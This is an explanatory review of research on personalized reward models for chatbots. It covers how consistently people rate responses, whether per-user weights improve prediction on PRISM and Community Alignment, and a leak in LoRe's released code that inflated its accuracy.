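Length had the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within about 50 words. The models followed this instruction only loosely, with a median response of 57 words, and 12.9% of responses ended mid-sentence because they hit a hard limit. Length still varied only over a narrow range, so the weight describes a preference among short answers.

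People who say they want facts may partly reward length. After each conversation, participants rated their favorite opening response on each of the seven qualities. They rated longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, though these associations are weak, at about 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. The count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no relation to how factual a response seemed.

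The features explain little of the variation in ratings. Which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen together explain 19.5% of the variance within a conversation. Adding the seven features that the survey covered raises this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raises it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raises it to 25.6%. The remaining 74.4% is the residual variance plus the effect of personal weights, because this statistical model gives everyone the same weights.

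The features partly capture differences between the 21 models. In later turns, participants rated two responses from the same model, and the weights from the opening turns predicted the preferred one in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs.

### Stated priorities follow perceptions more than text

If stated priorities reveal a person's weights, someone who cares more about safety should give a larger weight to caution, and likewise for the other qualities. Chen and Zheng first converted each person's sliders into relative priorities by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Someone who put every slider near 90 would otherwise seem to care about everything. They then let the weight on each feature depend on the matching priority:

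weight of person i on feature k = βₖ + γₖ × (relative priority of person i for quality k)

If γ is zero, the priority does not predict the weight. Averaged over the seven qualities, γ was 0.09 points with a standard error of 0.08, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Even at face value, it is far smaller than the shared weight of 3.69 on relevance. The clearest result for a single quality was that people who rated helpfulness as more important gave somewhat more weight to relevance, but this was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven qualities.

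The failure could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that counting words is a poor way to measure qualities such as safety. To separate these explanations, Chen and Zheng tried two other measures of each quality. The first combined all twelve features, weighted by how well each predicted what people perceived. The second ignored the response's text and used the reputation of the model that wrote it, meaning how strongly other participants thought its responses showed the quality. They built both measures from one half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

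With all three measures in one analysis, the average γ was 0.00 for the single features, 0.33 for the combined features and 0.85 (standard error 0.23) for the models' reputations. For example, people who put a high priority on good writing gave relatively higher ratings to models that others thought wrote well.

Some models may be better at everything, since reputations for the seven qualities are strongly correlated across models, but people's stated priorities also contain some information about specific qualities. The average γ was 0.93 when Chen and Zheng matched each priority with the reputation for the same quality, and −0.06 when they deliberately matched it with the reputation for a different one. After they removed each model's overall reputation, a smaller effect of 0.29 remained.

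The reputations may have an advantage partly because they average many people's opinions, which makes them more reliable than a feature of a single response. The result shows that people with different priorities lean toward different models, but a steerable model needs a score that can tell apart two replies from the same model, and the result doesn't provide one. Chen and Zheng did not test the scorers used in steerable models, which learn from human judgments and may match people's perceptions better than word counts do.

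The reasons people give right after a choice have a similar limitation. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much each quality had mattered when they chose their favorite response. Correlations between these answers and the matching survey sliders ranged from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to state preferences in the abstract, or may care about safety but have conversations in which it never comes up. Chen and Zheng found that people's reasons closely followed how well they thought the response had done on the same quality, but had almost no relation to the measured features. A reason such as "it was informative" may accurately describe a person's impression without identifying what caused it.

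The gap also appears in creative writing. Chen and Zheng cite an earlier study, LiteraryTaste, in which 60 readers stated their reading preferences and then each chose between 100 pairs of creative texts. The stated preferences were of limited use in modeling the choices.

### Asking for a shorter answer

Participants' written comments were more informative than their slider answers. After each conversation, they described what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and Zheng used rules to find comments that asked for shorter or longer answers, including complaints that a response was too wordy or needed more detail. About 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones.

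For each conversation, the researchers looked at the same person's requests in their other conversations. People who had made more requests for shorter answers gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Someone who asked for a shorter answer in one of five other conversations had a length weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who made no request. The typical weight was 5.56, so even this person probably still rewarded longer answers, but less strongly. If a developer responded to the request by giving length a negative weight, the model would probably write shorter answers than this person's ratings favor.

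The relationship also held when Chen and Zheng used only requests from earlier conversations, so people's comments predicted their later ratings. The relative priorities people gave in the survey added no detectable information about the length weight.

An independent coder checked a sample of the comments and found that about three quarters of the requests the rules had detected were real, but that the rules had missed around four fifths of all requests, especially indirect ones. Better detection might strengthen the relationship, though Chen and Zheng warn that such errors can bias an estimate in either direction.

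### Real differences that are hard to measure in one person

The requests suggest that people differ in how much they reward length. To measure how much, Chen and Zheng split each weight into three parts:

weight of person i in conversation c = shared weight + lasting deviation of person i + deviation in conversation c

The lasting deviation is the per-user deviation. The final part lets a person's weight change from one conversation to the next. A part's **variance component** is the amount of variation it contributes. A statistical model can estimate these amounts without estimating any one person's weights accurately.

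Some people use more of the rating scale than others, so the researchers divided each person's ratings by that person's typical spread. After this adjustment, the shared weight on length is 0.23. The table gives the standard deviation for each of the two kinds of deviation.

| Feature | Variation between people | Variation between one person's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 |
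| Refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |

People's weights on length varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around a mean of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people have a length weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% have a negative one. For most features, a person's weight varied at least as much between conversations as weights varied between people. At one extreme, people did not differ detectably in their average weight on relevance, but the weight changed a lot between conversations. At the other, a liking for lists and headings differed between people and stayed the same across each person's conversations.

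The differences between people were statistically significant for the first five features in the table. To check that their method doesn't find differences that aren't there, Chen and Zheng simulated 100 datasets with no lasting differences between people in the length weight. The test statistic never exceeded 5.7 in these datasets, compared with 103 in the real data. A simpler method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result, so the evidence depends mainly on the statistical model. The link between earlier requests and later ratings independently supports the result.

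Yet the researchers could not measure these differences reliably in any one person. They estimated each participant's weights twice, once from each random half of that person's conversations. If the estimates were accurate, a person with a high length weight in one half would also have a high one in the other. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

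These findings are compatible. Showing that people differ in the length weight requires estimating one number, the size of the spread, and 29,347 ratings are enough for that. Measuring everyone's weight requires estimating 1,396 numbers, each from about 21 ratings across a few conversations, which are too few for the errors to average out.

Chen and Zheng confirmed this with simulated participants whose weights differed by the amounts in the table. Estimates from the two halves of their data also barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.044 for length. In a test like this, the correlation is the share of variation in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between people. That share is about 4% here and the rest is error, so the typical error is almost five times as large as those differences.

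Suppose one person's true length weight is 0.06 and another's is 0.40. With errors of this size, estimates from three conversations each would put the two people in the right order only about 62% of the time. It would take roughly 60 conversations per person before half of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences between people. Better methods would need fewer, for example by giving little weight to conversations in which all the responses had similar lengths.

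Knowing each person's length weight exactly would explain only about 3% more of the variance in ratings (0.17 squared is about 0.03). The same calculation for all twelve features gives roughly 8%. That is probably too high because the features overlap, but it is comparable to the 6% that the same features explain with shared weights. Lasting personal differences are therefore not negligible, but data like PRISM's are too sparse to make use of them.

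### What personal information adds to prediction

Chen and Zheng then tested whether information about a person helped predict that person's choices in a new conversation, using the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations. Their baseline, a linear model with the same weights for everyone, ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. The table shows how held-out pairwise accuracy changed when they added information about the person or replaced the baseline with a stronger shared model.

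| Change to the baseline | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Sliders, matched with the models' reputations | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Personal weights on the features | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
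| Sliders, matched with the text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A stronger shared model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the most useful kind of personal information corrected about one prediction in 770, while using the stronger shared model corrected about one in 90. The researchers tried many kinds of information, so even the gain of 0.13 percentage points may be partly luck. Personal information can also lower accuracy, because a model that learns more relationships from limited data also learns more accidental ones.

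The stronger model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn that a feature helps only up to a point, or only together with another feature. About 0.35 points of its gain came from training on pairs of responses instead of individual ratings, and the other 0.76 came from replacing the weighted sum with trees. So using one tree model for everyone, with the same features, helped far more than personalizing the weighted sum.

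Personal weights slightly but detectably reduced the error in predicting ratings. This may help to predict how satisfied a person will be, but the weights did not change the predictions of which response the person would prefer. Accuracy also did not clearly improve for people with longer histories, although five or six conversations is still a short history.

### How often people repeat their own judgments

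If a person would choose differently when asked again, no model can reliably predict their choice. Preference datasets rarely include the repeated judgments needed to measure how often this happens.

PRISM contains some repeated ratings by accident. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of them. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with four fifths of the differences being below 15, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

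In 44 of these inconsistent cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One participant gave the same polite reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so this person's taste is unlikely to have changed in between. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as **non-attitudes**, survey researchers' term for answers people give without having an opinion.

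Another 14 were what the researchers call **constructed preferences**, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. On two occasions, one participant gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the participant may have noticed a different side each time. Both reactions are real, so the ratings aren't pure noise, but a single fixed weight can't reproduce them. The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to cases the researchers selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't mean that most PRISM ratings are meaningless.

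Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the average, because people who rated the harmfulness of prompts inconsistently gave scores about 13 points lower. A simpler explanation could be that these people moved the slider carelessly, which would put their average near the middle of the scale, below that of people who carefully rated mostly harmful prompts.

Asking people to repeat the same comparisons gives a cleaner estimate of how consistent their ratings are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of assistant responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They made the same choice again 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly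 better, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Because people agree with themselves on only 68% of repeated comparisons, the highest accuracy any model could reach on these comparisons is between 68% and 80%. The limit depends on how the inconsistency is distributed. If people pick their favorite 80% of the time in every comparison, they agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats, and the best possible model would be right 80% of the time. If they are completely consistent on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also agree with themselves 68% of the time, but the best possible model would be right only 68% of the time.

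Chen and Zheng's best shared model reached about 67% on PRISM. If PRISM's participants were as inconsistent as these ten people, noise would account for at least 60% of the model's errors, and possibly for nearly all of them. This estimate is rough, because the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons and has a margin of error of at least 11 points in either direction. PRISM's participants were probably also more consistent, because some of its 21 models were much worse than others, which made some choices easier.

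The largest study that deliberately repeated judgments concerns moral choices rather than chatbot responses. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, such as their number of dependent children and the years they would gain from a transplant. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

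On average, people departed from their usual answer in 6% to 20% of repeats, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when a comparison involved more trade-offs between the patients. A perfect model of these people's usual answers would be right 80% to 94% of the time, a higher limit than for the assistant responses. Patients described by eight facts are probably easier to judge consistently than two fluent paragraphs. The sample also favors careful people, because the researchers kept only those of the 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and returned for at least three sessions.

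Keswani and colleagues also tested whether each person's weights stayed the same over time. They fitted a separate model, a weighted sum of the eight facts, for each person in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Fitting errors alone would not explain this, because they would cause about the same disagreement between any two sessions. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts, while others seemed to change at random. The models were worst at predicting the choices of the least stable participants.

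## Models that fit separate weights for each user

PRISM has too few ratings per participant to estimate each person's weights separately. Low-rank reward models try to solve this by learning from all users at once. They assume that each person's preferences are a mix of a few shared components, so they only have to estimate a new user's mix from that user's choices. The number of components such a model needs is then an estimate of how many dimensions people differ on.

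### A shared basis and a short list of weights

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing reward model, Skywork. It removes the last step, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into one score, and keeps the list as the response's embedding, e(x, y). A direction is another list of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the response's score in that direction.

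LoRe learns K directions, v₁ to v_K, which all users share and which together make up the **basis**. User i's value for a response is

uᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ (vₖ · e(x, y))

LoRe is the fixed-weight model with learned axes instead of named ones. Each user's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the basis and all users' weights together to make the observed choices as likely as possible under the logistic rule. For a new user, LoRe keeps the basis fixed and fits only the K weights. With K = 8, it estimates 8 numbers from the user's choices instead of 4,096.

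Several related methods share information between users in other ways:

- PAL, the ideal-point model from 2024, comes in two versions, and Bose and colleagues point out that one of them is a special case of their own formula.
- Variational preference learning (VPL), also from 2024, uses a neural network to condense a user's past choices into a code of 512 numbers. A second network scores responses with the help of that code.
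- *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model's own parameters. Each user's adjustment is the product of one matrix that all users share and another that belongs to the user.

### Why accuracy plotted against K is a test

A single direction can represent any preference that everyone shares, even one that combines many qualities. For example, if all users weight helpfulness at 0.8 and humor at 0.2, a direction that scores 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × humor reproduces their values exactly. More directions can therefore improve the best possible predictions only if people's preferences differ.

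With K = 1, LoRe gives every user the same reward, because the only weight has to be 1. With K = 2, users can differ along one line between two extremes, and with K directions they can differ in K − 1 independent ways. Plotting held-out pairwise accuracy against K should show one of three shapes:

| Shape of the curve | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|
| Rises, then levels off at a small K | People differ in a few ways |
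| Keeps rising as K grows | People differ in many ways |
| Flat from K = 1 | Personal weights add nothing that the model can use |

The curve can mislead when data are scarce. Each additional direction adds 4,096 numbers to fit, so accuracy on new choices may fall at a large K even if people differ in many ways. Removing the personal weights from the fitted model and measuring accuracy again also helps check whether any gain comes from them.

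### The gains that LoRe reports

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with PAL, VPL and a single reward model for everyone, all built on the same embeddings. They used three datasets. The users in *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) are simulated. The other two datasets contain the choices of real people, from 40 annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and from 1,286 PRISM participants. In each dataset, they learned the basis from half of the users and treated the rest as new users, with a few choices each. The table gives average accuracy over both groups.

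| Test | One model for everyone | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| Simulated users with more similar tastes | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| PRISM | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% |

LoRe performed best in every comparison, but the paper does not show how accuracy changed with K. The researchers tried values from 2 to 50 and kept the one that did best on a validation set, but did not report which value that was. They ran the same search for PAL.

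The gains may also have causes other than personal taste. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe led the single model by 5.6 points when each user in the first group supplied 100 choices, but by 2.8 points with 150. The single model improved by 3.7 points with the additional data, so 100 choices per user was probably too few for it, and some of LoRe's lead may reflect how well each method learns from limited data.

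The most surprising result is on PRISM, where LoRe was right 71.0% of the time for new users and the single model 61.0%. LoRe had only about four examples from each of them. By comparison, the most useful personal information that Chen and Zheng found in PRISM added 0.13 points.

### Removing the personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to separate shared preferences from personal ones. It keeps LoRe's basis but splits each user's weights into a shared direction and a per-user deviation, wᵢ = w̄ + dᵢ, and allows negative values in both. Fitting penalizes large deviations, so a user's weights depart from the shared direction only when that user's choices support it. Setting every dᵢ to zero after fitting leaves one reward model for everyone, and the change in accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed.

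The main test used 200 people from Community Alignment, chosen at random from those who had written in English and had at least 50 usable pairs of responses. The median person had 225 pairs. The researchers used 60% of the conversation turns for fitting, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. They fitted the model with K = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, five times for each value.

The original Skywork reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition's accuracy was 3.0 percentage points higher at every value of K. Removing all the per-user deviations lowered its accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points between runs, so the whole gain came from the shared direction.

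At K = 1, signed weights still allow one kind of disagreement, because a user with a negative total weight has the opposite preferences from everyone else. The model assigned a negative total weight in 13 of 1,000 cases (200 people, five runs each), so almost nobody's choices looked like the reverse of the majority's.

Eldagla and colleagues then checked several ways in which the method could have missed real differences:

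- *The penalty on deviations might be too strong.* They tried nine strengths, including no penalty at all, and the deviations never helped.
- *People might have supplied too few choices.* The result was the same for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.
- *Fitting everything at once might favor the shared part.* They learned the basis and the shared direction from 140 people, then fitted only a deviation for each of 60 others.

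The last test resembles what a company would do with a new customer. The original reward model reached 63.8% on these 60 people.

| Choices from each new user | Shared direction only | Shared direction plus personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With few choices, the deviations fitted noise and made predictions worse. Even with 50 choices, the average preference worked slightly better for a new user.

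The shared direction hardly depended on which participants it was fitted to. A direction fitted to half of the 941 participants predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for a direction fitted to that second half. On PRISM, which has far less data per person, a person's own fitted direction was no more accurate than that of another person picked at random.

### Can the method find differences that exist?

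A flat curve would mean little if the method couldn't detect individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on the artificial dataset of 60 simulated users described earlier. The users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of the pairs. A single direction fitted to everyone was right 52% of the time, while a user's own direction was right 91% of the time. Averaged over four versions of the test, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

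The simulated users had varying tastes on ten concepts, yet accuracy stopped improving by K = 4. With a single direction, accuracy was 89% with signed weights and 51% for LoRe, whose weight must be positive. A plot of accuracy against K therefore shows how many directions are needed for prediction, which can be far fewer than the ways in which people differ. The concepts overlap in the embedding, and users who disagree strongly about one combination of them may be easy to predict from that combination alone. These results also show that this control mostly tests whether the method can find one large disagreement.

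The second control was the artificial preference described earlier, which split PRISM's users into two opposed halves and raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83. With this preference added, a user's own direction was right 88% of the time, while a single direction for everyone was right 57% of the time.

The artificial preference was very strong. Even at the weaker of the two strengths tested, it was half the total size of a typical difference between two responses. If that difference were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 numbers, only about 1/64 of it would lie along any one direction, so the added signal was roughly 32 times as large as a typical natural one. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker individual preferences, or ones that the embedding represents differently. Even on the artificial dataset, their method matched only about half the users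 to their own planted taste.

### The error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on the same Community Alignment data, using its released code, and LoRe did 3.2 points worse than the original reward model. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training data. Reward Basis Decomposition fitted 72.5% of the training choices and predicted 67% of new ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh on LoRe, because it nearly tied with the original model at K = 1, and picking K on a validation set, as is usual for LoRe, might have led to a small value.

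The researchers also found a formatting error in the released code. It stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected ones as a list, so every rejected response reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets, even in the test data. After the researchers corrected the error, apparently on PRISM, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the original reward model's accuracy.

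According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team told them in private correspondence that the error had affected the published accuracies. This second-hand account leaves the size of the effect unclear. LoRe reports 71% on PRISM, far below the 98% that the faulty code produced. Brackets would also have helped the single reward model, since one direction is enough to detect them, yet that model scored only 62.5%. The code behind the published table may therefore have differed from the released code. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the Reddit comparison, so nobody has shown whether the error affects LoRe's smaller gain there. Until someone repeats the PRISM experiment with clean data, the 71% is poor evidence that personal weights help.

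### One taste on which people differ

Movva and colleagues reached a more positive result on Community Alignment. They fitted a separate weight for each annotator on each of the 31 features whose names had passed their check, assuming that the weights for each feature follow a bell curve around the average. A wider curve means people differ more on that feature. The table lists the five features with the widest curves, and its last column gives the share of people whose weight has the opposite sign to the average. Movva and colleagues estimated the first share, and the other four follow from the same calculation.

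| Feature of the response | Average weight | Standard deviation between people | People with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemized list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
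| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

The standard deviation is about 0.07 for the least divisive features, such as whether a response discusses food. Most people like the same things to different degrees, and formatting is the main exception.

The researchers then tested whether personal weights improve prediction. They fitted a shared model to the less active half of the annotators, those with fewer than 100 annotations. For each of the more active annotators, they adjusted only the weight on prose versus lists, using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations. They measured prediction on the person's remaining conversations with AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Personalizing this weight raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a statistically significant gain that grew with the number of conversations used. The gain appeared sooner when they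 chose the conversations in which the responses differed most in formatting.

Movva and colleagues personalized only formatting, partly for safety. They argue that a developer can safely give people the layout they like, but that adapting to their political or moral views might trap them in an echo chamber.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used Community Alignment, but they set up the test differently in almost every respect.

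| | Movva and colleagues | Eldagla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal | One weight, on a feature known to divide people | K weights, on directions that the model has to discover |
| People tested | The more active half of the annotators | 200 people with at least 50 pairs |
| Data per person | Up to 16 conversations | Median of 225 pairs, about 135 of them for fitting |
| Shared model to beat | Fitted to other, less active annotators | Fitted to the same people |
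| Gain from personal weights | AUC up to 1.1% higher | Accuracy changed by 0.0007 |

The difference in features is probably the most important. One extra number per person is easy to estimate, and the researchers had measured in advance how much it varies, so the method could set how much weight to give each person's choices. Reward Basis Decomposition had to learn where people differ. With K = 8, its basis alone contains 32,768 numbers, and the 200 people supplied only about 27,000 pairs for fitting, so it could easily miss a modest difference in formatting. A lack of formatting information in the embedding is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found that the shared direction partly aligns with formatting.

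The choice of shared model also matters. The most active annotators may, as a group, like lists more or less than the least active ones. Personal weights would then correct for this group difference, and the gain would look like personalization even if everyone in the group had the same taste. Fitting the shared model to the active annotators as well would show how much of the gain remains. This objection doesn't affect the estimated spread of 0.42, which comes from comparing annotators with one another.

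The amount of data does not explain why the results conflict. The method that produced no gain probably had at least as many choices per person as the one that did, and it produced no gain even among the people who had supplied the most choices.

The two studies also use different metrics. AUC depends on how well a model ranks all the pairs by confidence, so it can improve when the model becomes more certain about the right answers, while accuracy changes only if the predicted winner changes. Chen and Zheng found something similar on PRISM, where personal weights reduced the error in predicted ratings without changing which response the model predicted a person would prefer.

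The numbers are closer than they look. Personal weights improved the results by about a point, even for the most divisive feature in the dataset and with a method designed to exploit it.

### Why simulated users cannot settle the question

Personalization methods often do well on benchmarks with simulated users, as LoRe did on PersonalLLM. To build PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with answers from eight strong language models, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user rates an answer by a weighted sum of its ten scores, with weights drawn at random. One setting controls whether users closely match a single reward model or mix several.

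Every simulated user therefore fits the fixed-weight model exactly, with at most ten axes. Because the researchers built the users this way, accuracy should level off by about K = 10. They also wanted users who disagree. The most popular answer won a majority for only about half of the prompts, compared with about 90% with a more common method, in which a reward model judges on behalf of a described person.

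Simulated users are also easier to predict than people. They don't change their minds, and Bose and colleagues used only each user's highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which removes the close calls. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim to offer a "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They intend the benchmark for testing algorithms, and it can be used to check whether a method recovers tastes present in the data, but not to find how many dimensions real tastes have.

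Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on simulated and real users. They argue that how much personalization can help depends on the gap between the accuracy of a shared model and the limit set by how consistent each person's own choices are. They also measured how much the users in each dataset disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which at least one user disagrees | How often the majority's choice matches each user's |
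|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 8 | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR (real annotators) | 5 | 49% | 81–87% |

P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style, so a shared model can do little better than chance. The methods' results differed by up to 36% when users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, where the researchers used the five annotators who had made the most comparisons, a shared model did about as well as the personalized ones. Only a method that showed a language model three of the user's past choices did worse.

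Dong and colleagues assume that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If so, a perfect personal model would beat the majority's choice on TL;DR by only 3 to 9 points. The gap might be larger if each annotator's own vote did not count toward the majority.

When Dong and colleagues adapted a general reward model to individual users, its scores on safety and reasoning tests also fell by up to 20% for users from the simulated datasets, but barely changed for users from TL;DR. Fitting a model to mathematically constructed preferences may pull it further from ordinary good judgment than fitting it to a real person's would.

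### What a flat curve rules out

On Community Alignment, K = 1 did as well as K = 20 because personal weights didn't help at any K. The flat curve therefore doesn't support a few dimensions, since a model without personal weights has no dimensions along which users differ. A curve that rises and then levels off, as it did for the simulated users, would be evidence that people differ in a few ways. Nobody has shown such a curve for real people on either dataset.

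The result is evidence against a few large differences that the embedding represents well, because the method found such differences when the researchers planted them. Many small differences are harder to rule out. Suppose a person's deviations typically shift the difference in value between two responses by 0.7, which turns an even choice into a 67% preference. If the whole shift came from one axis, 135 choices would be enough to estimate its weight of 0.7 usefully, with a standard error of about 0.17. If it came from 50 independent axes with a weight of 0.1 each, every weight would be smaller than its standard error. The personal model would then predict worse than the shared one, although the person's tastes are just as distinctive. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,600 choices.

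People may also hardly differ in ways that affect their choices. Distinguishing this from many small differences requires thousands of choices per person, and TL;DR comes closest to providing them. Its 40 most active annotators made about 4,000 comparisons each on average, and Dong and colleagues studied the five who made the most. The results for these five suggest that, for summaries of Reddit posts, personal differences are small and not just hard to measure. This may not extend to chatbots, because two summaries of the same post differ little in tone, values or layout, where people's tastes diverge in conversation.

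## Preferences that change with the request

LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition estimate one set of weights for each person from all of that person's choices. Averaging over those choices can hide a preference that reverses from one request to the next. Someone who wants jokes in a wedding toast and none in a condolence letter might put a weight of 0.5 on humor for the toast and −0.5 for the letter. If this person writes equally many of each, the average weight is 0, and a fixed-weight model treats them as indifferent to humor. Someone who wants one sentence for a fact and three pages for a travel plan could look indifferent to length for the same reason.

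We can represent such people by letting the weights depend on the request x:

uᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ(x) rₖ(x, y)

The formula can predict new choices only if similar requests have similar weights, and even then it needs more data. If a person judges 20 comparisons spread evenly over four kinds of request, each kind has only five, which doubles the standard error of every weight. Still, the weights probably do depend somewhat on the request, since Chen and Zheng found that in PRISM the weight on length varied as much between one person's conversations as between people.

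### Changing the scores instead of the weights

A defender of fixed weights can reply that the axis scores already depend on the request. Instead of measuring how much humor a reply contains, a scorer could measure how well its humor fits the occasion. Suppose a model can write a joking or a plain reply to each of two requests:

| Request | Reply | Helpfulness | Amount of humor | Fitting humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
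| Toast | Joking | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Toast | Plain | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Condolence letter | Joking | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Condolence letter | Plain | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Ana wants jokes in the toast but not in the letter. If she puts 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.5 on the amount of humor, the joking reply wins by 7.0 to 4.0 for both requests, which is wrong for the letter. If she puts the second 0.5 on how well the humor fits the request instead, the joking reply still wins by 7.0 to 4.0 for the toast, but the plain reply wins by 7.5 to 3.5 for the letter. The same weights then pick the reply she wants for both requests. This change works for everyone who agrees with Ana about what fits, however much they care about it.

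Ben's family remembers its dead with funny stories, so he wants jokes in both the toast and the letter. His weight on fitting humor must be above 0.07 to get the toast right and below −0.07 to get the letter right, so no single weight works for both. The developer could offer two axes, fitting humor and amount of humor, since a positive weight on the amount fits Ben's choices. Two axes with weights of either sign cover every combination of tastes for two kinds of request. If people's tastes in complaint letters are unrelated to their tastes in the other two, the developer needs a third axis.

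To see the general rule, we can split each weight into three parts:

wᵢₖ(x) = sₖ(x) + dᵢₖ + eᵢₖ(x)

Here s changes with the request in the same way for everyone, d is each user's fixed deviation, and e depends on both the person and the request. Since s adds the same amount to a reply's value for all users, a developer can turn it into one new axis on which everybody has a weight of 1. The deviations d are ordinary fixed weights. Only e requires more axes, up to one for each quality in each kind of request. With three qualities and ten kinds of request, a person could need 30 weights instead of three. Evidence that the average person wants different things for different requests is thus compatible with a few fixed weights, which may be inadequate only if people also disagree about how preferences should change with the request.

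### Differences between kinds of request

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, sorted conversations from Chatbot Arena by scenario, such as creative writing, coding and advice. GPT-4-Turbo rated the responses on 29 properties, and the researchers fitted separate weights for each scenario. How much people valued each property varied greatly between scenarios. For example, people disliked replies in which the model admitted its limits, especially when the request was unsafe.

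Most scenarios had only 400 comparisons from which to estimate 29 weights, so part of the variation is noise. The people who ask for code may also differ from those who ask for poems. The method gives everyone who voted in a scenario the same weights, so it measures s, the part that better scorers could account for.

In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) looked for changes in one person's preferences between requests. In one of their examples, the same annotator preferred numbered steps for a question about lasagne and flowing prose for a question about last-minute studying. Each example relies on a single choice per prompt, so the difference could be chance.

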